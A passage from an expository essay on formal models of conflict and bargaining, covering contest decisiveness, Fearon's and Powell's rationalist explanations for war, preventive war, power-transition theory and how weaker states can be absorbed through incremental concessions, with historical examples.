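A later paper, *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2014), extended the game and found a stronger effect of repetition. Some groups that played repeatedly stopped fighting altogether, often after much conflict at the start. Players had to send a costly signal to reach peace. In the version without repetition, letting losers destroy resources could also reduce fighting, presumably because it left the winner with less to take.

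These experiments are better evidence about how people respond to incentives than about how wars end. Durham and colleagues cite Vietnam as a small nation that defeated a larger one, but the war fits the model poorly because the United States never risked losing its own output there. It therefore had less at stake than the model's richer agent.

If neither side armed, the agents with 70 and 30 units could keep everything they produced. But if one of them armed even slightly, it could seize all 100 units. If war destroys output, the poorer agent has reason to keep the peace only when at least 70% would be lost, because otherwise attacking would leave it with more than its own 30 units. With 50 units each, a loss of 50% would be enough. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019) similarly finds that the chance of unarmed peace depends on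 how destructive war is, how secure output is, and how equal the agents are at the start.

This could give a rich agent a reason to make its rival richer. If the agent with 70 units gave away 20 and peace followed, it would have 50, twice its expected income from fighting at γ = 1. *Peace in an unequal world* (Baier and Rittmannsberger, 2025) describes a registered experiment with students in which the richer player can make such a transfer before the game.

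### Why anarchy breaks down

An agent that loses a fight in the simple model loses its output but keeps the resources that produced it, so it can start again next year with the same 30 units. In his 1995 article on anarchy, Hirshleifer looked at agents who fight over the resources themselves, such as miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, or animals defending a territory. He described anarchy as a "spontaneous order" in which each contestant balances fighting against using what it already holds. In his account, this order lasts only under the two conditions mentioned earlier, low decisiveness and sufficient income.

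Decisiveness (γ) matters more here because the winner of one fight has more to spend on the next. Suppose that two agents start with equal land, each spends a fixed share of what it holds on fighting, and one agent's share is a tenth larger than the other's. After each round, they divide the land in proportion to their chances of winning. At γ = 0.5, the agent that fights harder ends up with 1.1 times as much land as its rival, and at γ = 0.9 with 2.4 times as much. At γ = 1, the ratio of its land to its rival's grows by a tenth every round without settling, and exceeds 100 after 50 rounds. Above γ = 1, the ratio grows faster.

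The survival condition can fail even between equals, because higher decisiveness (γ) makes both sides fight more and produce less. In the simple model, two agents with 50 units each expect an income of 50 / (1 + γ). If each needs 20 units to survive, neither expects enough once γ is above 1.5. More rivals make the problem worse. With four agents of 50 units each and γ = 1, three-quarters of all resources go into fighting, and each agent's income is only 12.5.

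Hirshleifer argued that anarchy can give way either to a more organised system such as hierarchy, which usually means some form of absorption, or to a formless condition he called "amorphy".

A survival minimum also gives agents a reason to fight harder than this year's income would justify. In the example with 90 and 10 units at γ = 2, suppose an agent dies if its income falls below 10. The poorer agent survives in equilibrium, with an income of 11.2. But if the richer agent puts 23.8 units into fighting instead of 22.4, the poorer agent's income falls to 9.9 and it dies. The richer agent loses only about 0.1 units of income, and the poorer one can't respond because it already puts all its units into fighting. From the next year, the richer agent can put all 90 of its units into production, even if it never takes over the dead rival's land.

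With 70 and 30 units, γ = 1 and a minimum income of 20, the richer agent could starve the poorer one by raising the amount it puts into fighting from 25 to 31 units, which would lower its own income by about 0.6 units. The poorer agent can't do the same, because even if it put all 30 of its units into fighting, the richer one would still have an income of about 20.5. Under the paradox of power, the poorer agent has an equal chance in the fight, but a richer rival willing to give up a little income can still starve it.

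### Free-riding inside groups

Hausken found that coexistence can survive high decisiveness because the members of a group may leave the fighting to one another. Suppose two groups of ten compete for a prize of 100 units, which the winning group divides equally, and each member supplies their effort from their own resources. A member whose effort raises the group's expected winnings by two units receives only 0.2 units of that increase. At γ = 1, two single agents would each spend 25 units on this contest, but each group of ten would spend only 2.5 in total.

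In Hirshleifer's model, the mixture of fighting and production breaks down abruptly once decisiveness passes a certain level. In Hausken's model, the mixture survives even when each agent needs a high income, and it becomes easier to upset only gradually as decisiveness rises. High costs of fighting, equal group sizes and differences in fighting efficiency also make it easier to upset. Fewer groups can coexist as decisiveness rises, but more can coexist as the cost of fighting rises.

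This kind of coexistence depends on every group having trouble getting its members to fight. A ruler who can compel them could behave much more like Hirshleifer's single agent, while the neighbours still struggle to raise an army. Qin's registration of all adult men may have had this effect. But its rivals also raised armies of hundreds of thousands, so free-riding can't have been much of an obstacle for them by then.

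## Why would rivals fight when they could agree on a division?

The rulers in the conquest game cannot sign treaties, and in its basic version their wars destroy nothing. Real wars are destructive, and rulers can usually talk before they fight. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar result in advance and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most accounts of war overlook this. A state's expected gain from fighting isn't enough to explain a war, because both the state and its enemy might have gained more from a settlement.

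Lake and Wan (2025) write in *Paradigm Shift* that textbooks on international relations now treat war as a failure of bargaining. On this view, power affects which side gets more from a settlement but not the probability of war. This would benefit weak agents, since even a much stronger rival should prefer to take its larger share peacefully. The argument holds only if the two sides know enough about each other and can keep their agreements.

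### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The stronger state would win a war with probability 0.8, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A war is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the weaker one. Both do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 0.7 and 0.9, which is called the bargaining range. In general, if p is the stronger state's chance of winning, c₁ is its cost of fighting and c₂ is the weaker state's, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, so its width equals the total cost of the war.

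The weaker state keeps between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how the two bargain. The stronger state will demand 0.9 if it can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but gets only 0.7 if the weaker state makes the offer. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, point out that a division in proportion to military strength, here 0.8 and 0.2, needs no treaty to protect it, because each state prefers its share to a war as long as both know the odds and neither gains by striking first.

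A peaceful settlement can still end in absorption. If a war would do the weaker state damage worth 0.2 or more, fighting would be worth nothing to it, so it would do at least as well by handing over the whole territory.

Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide whatever is in dispute as finely as they want. He thinks states can usually make a division possible by adding money or other issues to the bargain. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

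Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that a better deal than war exists even if nobody can divide the prize. Two states that want the same throne could draw lots, giving each the same chance of winning as a war would. In the example above, the draw would be worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the two sides, while war would be worth 0.7 and 0.1. But the loser of the draw could still go to war, and no authority would stop it. Powell therefore classifies these disputes as commitment problems, in which an agent cannot bind itself to a promise it will later want to break.

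An advantage to striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose the stronger state has a 0.95 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.65 chance if the weaker state does. If war costs each side 0.1, the stronger state needs at least 0.85 of the territory to stay at peace, and the weaker state, with a 0.35 chance of winning if it attacks first, needs at least 0.25. These shares add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both, although both would still prefer some divisions to a war in which neither struck first. In Fearon's model, this happens whenever the gap between the stronger state's two chances, here 0.3, is larger than the total cost of war, here 0.2.

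Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first often causes a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology. He thinks the temptation more often makes other problems worse by narrowing the bargaining range.

### When the two sides judge the war differently

In Fearon's example, two sides bargain over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $20, so fighting is worth $30 to each and they can agree on many divisions. But if both feel certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

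Something similar happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. It couldn't easily correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

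A strong state may also misjudge how much its rival fears a war. In the example of the territory worth 1, suppose war would cost the weaker state either 0.05 or just over 0.2, and only the weaker state knows which. The stronger state can safely demand 0.85. If it demands everything, the weaker state gives in only if its cost is the higher one. If the stronger state thinks there is a 60% chance of this, and war is worth 0.7 to it, demanding everything is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. This is more than 0.85, so it does better by attempting a complete takeover, even with a 40% risk of war. Talking may not help, because the weaker state would say that war costs it little whether or not that was true.

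Baliga and Sjöström distinguish uncertainty about the costs of war from uncertainty about military strength. If only the costs are uncertain, both sides would accept a mediator's proposal to divide the territory in proportion to strength. But if strength is uncertain, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong state needs a larger share to stay at peace, so a weak one has reason to pretend to be strong.

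Powell argues that uncertainty explains the start of some wars better than their length. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew a lot about each other. He also thinks uncertainty is a poor explanation for the start of the Second World War. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made concessions, then became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of them.

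### How a shift in power closes the range

Two sides that agree about everything may still fight if one of them is about to become stronger. Suppose they divide one unit of value every year, forever. The declining side would win a war now with chance p, but from next year on, its chance would be p − Δ. The winner takes all future value, minus a share d that the fighting destroys. Both sides discount the future by δ.

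If the declining side fights now, it can expect

p(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive this year is the whole unit. From next year, the rising side would win a war with chance 1 − p + Δ, so it will refuse anything less than (1 − p + Δ)(1 − d) a year. The declining side can keep at most the rest, which makes the total value of peace to it

1 + δ[1 − (1 − p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ)

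War follows if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives Powell's condition in a simple form:

p(1 − d) + δ(1 − p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1

With p = 0.7, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.63 + 0.81 × (0.3 + Δ). It exceeds 1 when Δ is above about 0.16.

Suppose Δ is 0.2. All the value from now on is worth 10 today. The declining side expects 6.3 from fighting now and at most 5.95 from peace, so it attacks, and the rising side expects only 2.7 from the war. Both would do better under a permanent division that gave the declining side 0.65 a year and the rising side 0.35, worth 6.5 and 3.5 today. But from next year the rising side could get 0.45 a year by fighting, so it would not keep to 0.35. Each side understands the other perfectly, and neither wants war for its own sake.

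A war to stop a rival from growing stronger is called a preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the terms it will have to accept in peace, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, control of more oil would have given it leverage over the United States, which relied on oil imports, though nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States next. Fearon notes that the declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, the rising side couldn't demand them, and there would be no reason to fight now.

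The table shows how large the coming loss of strength must be to make war unavoidable when p is 0.7.

| Share destroyed by war | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 20% | Never | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 30% | Never | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Patience makes war more likely here, because a patient declining side cares more about the poor terms it will face in later years. Peace is easier to keep when war would destroy more. The starting balance matters less. At δ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the critical loss is about 0.18 if p is 0.5 and 0.13 if p is 0.9.

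The speed of the shift matters. If the same fall of 0.2 happens in equal steps over four years, the rising side can prevent a war by giving up its entire share until the shift is complete. The declining side would then expect about 7.05, more than the 6.3 it could get by fighting. In Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in a single period is larger than the amount that peace would save.

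A preventive war puts both sides' survival at risk. In the example, the rising side has a 70% chance of losing everything, and the declining side, though still much stronger, has a 30% chance. If the declining side could accept its decline, both would survive with different shares.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon concludes that in the case of the First World War, fear of decline probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, without being enough to cause it. They feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

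### Other reasons to refuse a settlement

Even if the balance of power is steady, the cost of maintaining it may lead to war. Suppose a state receives 0.6 of the value each year but must spend 0.15 on deterring its rival, which leaves 0.45. If it has a 60% chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of all future value, and victory would let it disarm, it can expect 0.54 a year by attacking. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower, who apparently believed that deterrence would work, worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

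Leaders may also gain from a war that their country would do better to avoid. Powell describes a state with two factions, in which the one in power keeps most of the resources. Suppose it keeps 80%, and has a 50% chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 70% chance after a victory. If the state has a 70% chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the value, the state as a whole would accept any share above 63%, but the ruling faction would fight unless the state got about 78%. The rival state would rather fight than give up more than 73%, so it can't reach a settlement with the ruling faction. The other faction would promise the rulers a larger share in return for peace, but it could break the promise once it took office.

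### Is equality dangerous or safe?

A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He saw international politics as a hierarchy in which a dominant state shapes the rules to suit itself and its allies. In his theory, peace is secure while that state is far stronger than any challenger, but is in danger when a dissatisfied state grows nearly as strong. According to *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), Organski thought that industrialisation could change the distribution of power faster than the international order could adjust.

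Many supporters of the balance of power instead expect equal power to keep the peace, because neither side can count on an easy victory. They regard a dominant state as a threat to everyone else. How weaker states might join forces to create such a balance is a separate problem.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to measure the power of the leading states since about 1860. They studied 20 cases, each a pair of leading powers over roughly twenty years. Major wars broke out in five of the ten cases where the two powers were equal and one was overtaking the other. There were none in the six cases where the two were equal but neither was overtaking, or in the four where one was clearly stronger. This suggests that overtaking is dangerous, but 20 cases are very few, and several of the five that ended in war come from the two world wars.

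Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely if one side had an overwhelming advantage. But this mattered less than whether the two shared a border, were allied, had advanced economies or were democracies. So the evidence suggests that war is less likely under preponderance than under equality, although many equal pairs never had much reason to fight.

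Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) gives a more recent and much better-known count. It lists 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Allison chose the cases by historical judgement and did not compare them with pairs of states whose relative power was stable, so the count is weak evidence that rising powers cause wars, and 12 in 16 is not a reliable estimate of the probability of the next war.

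Researchers also disagree about who attacks and when. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. He and Kugler later found that war tended to come after the challenger had moved ahead. In the preventive-war model, the declining state attacks while it still has the advantage. This seems easier to explain than an early attack by the challenger, which could improve its odds by waiting. The historical record doesn't settle the question, partly because a state can be in both positions at once. In 1914, Germany was a challenger to Britain and feared being overtaken by Russia.

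The preventive-war model doesn't fit slow industrial growth very well either. A challenger whose chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over twenty years gains only 0.01 a year. At δ = 0.9, a shift that small wouldn't make war unavoidable even if fighting destroyed nothing.

### When power and benefits do not match

Both theories leave out how much each side already has. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would gain more from fighting than from the present division. A state with share q and chance p of winning is dissatisfied when p(1 − d) is greater than q. The table applies this to two states, A and B, with d at 10%.

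| A's chance of winning | A's present share | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Dissatisfied state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | Neither |
| 50% | 80% | 0.45 | 0.45 | B |
| 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.18 | Neither |
| 80% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.18 | A |

Both equality and preponderance of power can be safe (rows one and three) or dangerous (rows two and four), depending on whether each side's share of the benefits roughly matches its share of the power. In an earlier article, *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), Powell found that war was least likely when these shares matched.

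If both sides knew everything, a mismatch wouldn't lead to war, because the satisfied state would concede just enough to make fighting pointless. In the second row, A would give B another 0.25 of the total and keep 0.55, which is better than the 0.45 it could expect from a war. But if A doesn't know how strong B is or how much B fears a war, it may offer too little to prevent one. When neither side is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten to attack, so neither has to guess how much to offer.

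This can partly reconcile the two theories. A dominant state often divides the benefits to suit itself when it is strongest. If a challenger then grows, its share of the benefits may stay low while its power approaches the dominant state's, as in the second row. Equality of power would then look dangerous in the historical record, though the danger would come from the outdated division of benefits.

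William Reed and colleagues tested the relation between power, benefits and conflict in *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008). Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel repeated the analysis in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) with a different measure of power, because the standard one, a ratio of the two sides' military and economic capabilities, predicted the outcomes of disputes barely better than random guessing. With the new measure, conflict was always most likely when the state with the least benefits had a preponderance of power. This contradicts the original study's conclusions and supports the idea that a mismatch between power and benefits leads to conflict. The standard measure's poor predictions also cast doubt on older tests that relied on similar measures, including many that linked equality of power with war.

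The 6-and-3 example has the same kind of mismatch at γ = 2, since the richer side holds 67% of the resources but would win 80% of the time. The poorer side could make up the difference with a concession, but this would also reduce its chance of winning the next fight.

### Could they bargain over the shift itself?

Chadefaux objects that the rising side need not rely on promises, because it could give up some of the weapons or resources that would make it stronger. In his model, two states bargain over both territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. He proves that they never fight in equilibrium, however large and rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

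In the earlier example, the declining side attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.5. If the rising side gives up enough forces to limit the fall to 0.6, peace can be worth as much as 6.76 to the declining side, compared with 6.3 from fighting. The rising side also does better by remaining weaker, because it would then get 3.24 rather than the 2.7 it could expect from a preventive war.

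States have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century, the minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of France's navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive war. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux argues that the treaty eased serious tension between Britain and the United States, whose navy was growing quickly. It is hard to know whether they would have fought without it. Japan, which also signed, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

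Such a bargain may protect its parties at someone else's expense. When Russia won a series of victories over Turkey in 1769, Austria feared the growth of Russian power and seemed ready to fight. In 1772, Russia, Austria and Prussia restored the balance by each taking land from Poland. Russia and Austria stayed at peace, but the three powers had absorbed part of a weaker state, and by 1795 they had taken the rest.

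Some sources of power are hard to trade. A state can't hand over its soldiers' morale or experience, although Chadefaux thinks it can usually compensate by giving up more equipment. It also can't give up only part of its first nuclear weapon. If its strength comes from economic growth, reducing its power would also reduce its income, and he doubts that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours.

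Other rivals may make an agreement harder too. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and in Chadefaux's three-state model this can make war the better choice. Leaders may also face opposition at home. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in 1930, someone tried to assassinate him.

Each side must also be able to see what the other is doing. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs, which observes that economic growth rarely causes large and rapid shifts in power. Most come from decisions to invest in weapons. If rivals could see such a decision clearly, they would threaten a preventive war, and the state would not invest. So a preventive war over weapons requires uncertainty about whether the other side is building them.

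Suppose two states divide the value 0.7 to 0.3, in proportion to their strength, and the weaker one may be secretly working on a weapon that would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the stronger state expects 7 from peace if there is no weapon, about 4.8 if there is one, and 6.3 from attacking now. It attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is more than about one in three. At that level of suspicion, most of the states it attacks could be innocent. The weaker state can protect itself only by proving it has no programme, which may require letting in its rival's inspectors.

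Chadefaux's example of the European Coal and Steel Community shows one way to make such proof easier. From 1951, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries, both essential to war, under a common authority that could monitor them. The authority had no army to enforce its decisions, but it could warn each country early if the other began to break the agreement. This allowed West Germany's economy to keep growing without France having to guess the purpose of that growth.

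## Can a weaker agent be absorbed one concession at a time?

A state that gives up land to avoid a war also loses the taxes and recruits the land supplied, so it will be weaker when its rival makes the next demand. In Fearon's 1996 model, a state in this position usually gives way rather than fight at once. How much it eventually loses depends mostly on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war.

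### Why the weaker state accepts each slice

Each year, one state announces a new division of the territory, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Fearon suggests thinking of the demand as a sudden land grab. If the victim fights, its odds of winning depend on last year's division, because the attacker has had no time to turn the new land into military strength. If the victim accepts, the new division sets the odds for a war next year. The winner of a war keeps all the territory for good.

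Suppose the larger state holds 60% of the territory and makes the demands. The whole territory is worth 1 a year, δ is 0.9, a war costs each side 1, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory (γ = 1). A war now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the smaller state. If the larger state takes another 1% of the territory, the smaller one can accept, keep 0.39 for the year, and still fight next year at slightly worse odds. This is worth

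0.39 + 0.9 × (0.39 × 10 − 1) = 3

So the smaller state will give up 1% but would fight rather than give up more. The same calculation applies the next year, and the state loses another 1%. After thirty years it holds 10%, and a war is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so it does no better by fighting than by handing over the rest.

With γ at 1, each slice is c(1 − δ)², where c is the smaller state's cost of war. If c doubles, the slices double too. If δ rises to 0.95, they shrink to a quarter of a percent, because a patient state cares more about being weak later.

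The smaller state knows from the start that it will eventually disappear. It accepts because most of the losses are far in the future, and everything it will hold until then is worth 3 today, the same as a war. The larger state gets the remaining 7, compared with 5 from a war, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. The smaller state would like to stop the process by threatening war over the first slice, but its rival knows that 1% of the territory isn't worth a war.

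If land had no effect on military strength, the larger state would take 10% in the first year and then stop. When land does affect strength, the smaller state resists harder and loses the same 10% over ten years, but the larger state then keeps demanding more.

### When do the concessions stop?

At γ = 1, the outcome depends entirely on who makes the demands. Even a state with 20% of the territory could slowly absorb one with 80% if the smaller state were the only one able to make demands. Fearon points out that other bargaining rules could lead to very different results in this case.

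The rules matter less when γ is well above or below 1. A state would rather fight than keep its present share forever if its chance of winning exceeds that share by more than c(1 − δ), or 0.1 in the example. Fearon proves that such a state won't make a steady series of concessions, because it would do better to fight before its odds got worse. The proof covers any bargaining rules that let both sides choose war every year.

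The threshold is γ = 1, as in the conquest game. At an even split, gaining 1% of the territory raises a state's chance of winning by about γ percentage points. If γ is above 1, the larger state's chance of winning is greater than its share of the territory, so concessions tend to make it larger still. If γ is below 1, the smaller state has this advantage, and concessions move the division towards equality.

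At γ = 2, the larger state in the example would rather fight than keep its current share if it holds between 61% and 88% of the territory. Below 61%, its advantage in a war is too small to make fighting worthwhile, and above 88%, too little is left to gain. If it starts with 60% and makes the demands, it can take about 1.1% of the territory in the first year and 2.4% in the ninth. The smaller state then holds a quarter of the territory and has a one-in-ten chance of winning a war. It loses the rest within two years.

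A weak state that makes the demands itself can keep a little land, because at some point its rival won't think the remainder is worth a war. With the same numbers, it would keep about 12% of the territory, or 1% if δ were 0.99. Fearon compares this to Paul Kecskemeti's observation that the losers of wars often keep some bargaining power even after their armies are destroyed.

At γ = 0.5, a state with 20% of the territory has a one-in-three chance of winning a war, so it can demand some land back. The larger state gives up about half a percent in the first year. If the larger state sets the terms throughout, the split settles at 71% and 29%. If war cost only a tenth as much, the split would settle at about 52% and 48%.

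The same contrast appears in the simpler calculation used earlier for the 9 units, in which each period's share equals the odds of winning in the period before:

| Period | Larger share at γ = 2 | Larger share at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

At γ = 2, each step squares the ratio of the two holdings, and at γ = 0.5, each step takes its square root. Unlike Fearon's equilibrium, this calculation leaves out the costs of war and assumes that nobody looks ahead. The larger share also grows much faster, from 60% to 83% in two periods, whereas the larger state in the previous example took nine years to go from 60% to 75%.

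The smaller state can survive even when decisiveness is high. At γ = 2, neither side in the example would prefer war to the current division if each holds between 39% and 61%. One-sided demands can still push the division out of this range. Fearon suspects that a division within the range would last if any change needed both sides' consent, but he doesn't prove it.

### When the next slice is too large

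The peaceful sequence of concessions requires that states can divide territory into small pieces and that a small transfer has only a small effect on military strength. If either condition fails, the weaker state may fight.

Suppose γ is 2 and the territory consists of ten provinces that nobody can split. A state with four provinces expects 2.1 from a war. It would get only 0.8 from giving up one province, because it would be so much weaker afterwards, so it would fight to keep all four. Its rival expects 5.9 from a war and 6 from leaving the border alone, so the border stays where it is. If the rival could take smaller slices, the same state would lose everything in eleven years.

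When one state has seven provinces and the other has three, they go to war. The smaller state expects 0.55 from fighting but only 0.2 from giving up a province, because it would keep the other two for a year and then be too weak to refuse any demand. The larger state expects 7.4 from war and 7 from peace.

Fearon uses this result to fill a gap in the old argument that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics of that argument asked why the weaker side wouldn't make concessions. In his model, the weaker side may refuse if even the smallest possible concession would weaken it too much. War then happens only at moderate imbalances, because neither side gains enough by fighting when power is roughly equal or extremely unequal.

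A natural barrier can have the same effect. Suppose two states each hold half the territory, on opposite banks of a river, and whichever side gets across is sure to win. If the state with the better army has a 70% chance of winning from its own bank, it expects 6 from a war and 5 from peace. The other state expects 2 from a war. Both would prefer a permanent division of 65% and 35%, worth 6.5 and 3.5, to war. But once the stronger state had land across the river, it could take the rest, so the weaker state fights rather than give up any land on its side. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as strategic territory whose loss might have this effect.

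Powell (2006) treats the Munich crisis over Czechoslovakia as bargaining of this type. In 1938, Germany gained the Sudetenland, which contained many of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and it occupied Prague less than six months later. Unlike the state on the river, Czechoslovakia didn't fight. Britain and France had refused to support it, so its leaders probably expected too little from a war to fight one, even before they gave up the fortifications.

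Other weak states have fought when defeat seemed almost certain, including Finland in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994. Fearon suggests that they may have hoped for outside help or wanted a reputation for resistance, or that their leaders had different interests from their citizens. His model leaves out all of these, so it may exaggerate how readily states disappear without a fight.

### Buying off an armed opposition

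A government facing an armed opposition may also try to absorb it gradually. Powell's *Monopolizing Violence and Consolidating Power* (2013) models a government that decides each period how much to offer the opposition and how fast to consolidate its own power. The opposition can accept the offer and let the consolidation go ahead, or fight to disrupt it. The government always tries to gain a monopoly of violence if it has what Powell calls coercive power, roughly the ability to weaken the opposition by making fighting less worthwhile.

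As in the preventive-war model, power can shift peacefully only if it doesn't shift too fast. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* applies this limit to rival factions inside a state. Suppose the country's income is 1 a year, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and fighting now is worth 3 to the opposition. If consolidation would reduce the value of fighting next year to 2, the government must pay the opposition 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 this year to avoid a fight, which is more than it has. If it pays its entire income, it can reduce the value to about 2.2. It can eliminate the opposition without a fight by paying its entire income for three years and about 0.4 in the fourth.

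A bad harvest would slow a peaceful takeover or lead to war, because the government would have less to offer. Loans or foreign aid would make a peaceful takeover easier.

Security may also make the whole economy grow once the government has a monopoly on violence. Powell calls these gains contingent spoils. If they are small, the government buys the opposition off as fast as it peacefully can, but if they are large, it tries to win by force. Larger spoils make peaceful absorption less likely because a long buyout delays the growth, which gives the government more reason to accept the losses of a war.

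The statistical evidence for Powell's general mechanism comes mostly from American state politics. For example, parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies harder to reverse. Powell acknowledges that we can learn little from this about places with weak institutions, where armed rivals are more common.

### Small seizures of territory

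States often take land in small pieces. Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* counts 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli, meaning that it took the land without the other side's consent and left that side to accept the loss or try to reverse it. According to the article *Salami Tactics*, Altman found that states were about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by threats. This fits Fearon's treatment of a demand as a land grab.

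The small, quick seizures that Altman described in *Foreign Affairs* have become more typical. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he writes that before 1945 attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but that they now increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison.

Crimea had many residents and soldiers when Russia seized it in 2014. The Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* reports that Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

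These figures show that slicing is common, but they are weak evidence that it leads to absorption. An empty valley or a small island adds little to a state's military strength, so losing it hardly affects the next round of bargaining. This is closer to Fearon's case in which land doesn't affect the odds and the demands stop. The motives may also have little to do with building up power. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, attributes many land grabs to concerns about image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. The book draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945.

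The American annexation of Florida is a clearer case of one slice leading to another. *Salami Tactics* describes how the United States took the area around Baton Rouge in 1810, after encouraging a local rebellion against Spain, and the district of Mobile in 1813. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson seized nearly all the remaining Spanish forts. Spain gave up all of Florida the next year in return for a fixed border further west and up to $5 million towards private claims against Spain. The American negotiator, John Quincy Adams, explicitly renounced Texas in the treaty, but six years later, as president, he told his minister in Mexico to ask for part of it.

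Fearon's model explains only some of this. Spain gave way largely because it had a great deal to lose from a war with the United States, which would have threatened the rest of its collapsing empire. Losing Baton Rouge probably did much less to change the military balance.

### Where can a defender draw a line?

*Salami Tactics* models a defender that is unsure whether more demands will follow. The defender retaliates if the land and influence it expects to save are worth more than what it would lose by retaliating. Suppose an attacker seizes an island worth 2 to the defender. The defender would lose 3 by retaliating, but would have an even chance of recovering the island and preventing later losses, which would total 10 if more demands followed. If it is certain that they will follow, retaliation saves 0.5 × (2 + 10) = 6 on average, so it retaliates. If it thinks the chance of more demands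 is only 20%, retaliation saves 0.5 × (2 + 0.2 × 10) = 2 on average, so it gives up the island. It retaliates only when it thinks the chance is above 40%.

Attackers therefore have good reason to seem easily satisfied. Hitler justified the annexation of Austria by appealing to national self-determination, and President Monroe blamed Jackson for exceeding his orders. A defender that sees through such claims is more likely to resist, but it may still give way, as the weaker state in Fearon's model does even though it expects every future demand.

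A garrison can help by making it impossible to take the land without a fight. The attacker must then decide whether to start a war, a decision that falls to the defender after an unopposed seizure. Punishment that lets the attacker keep the land is less reliable. Russia could expect sanctions for its actions in Ukraine in 2014, but went ahead anyway. *Salami Tactics* suggests that accepting such punishment can be rational when the gains are large and hard to reverse.

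A line is also easier to defend if crossing it would do serious damage at once, as with the river. Fearon notes that nationalist feeling can make a territory effectively impossible to divide, so a state might have a reason to fight over a village. In the example with ten provinces, refusing to split any of them protects a state that holds four. A state that holds three does no worse on average by refusing, since small slices would also leave it with only 0.55. But refusing brings an immediate war, in which it has an 84% chance of losing everything.

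## Can patient agents keep the peace by threatening retaliation?

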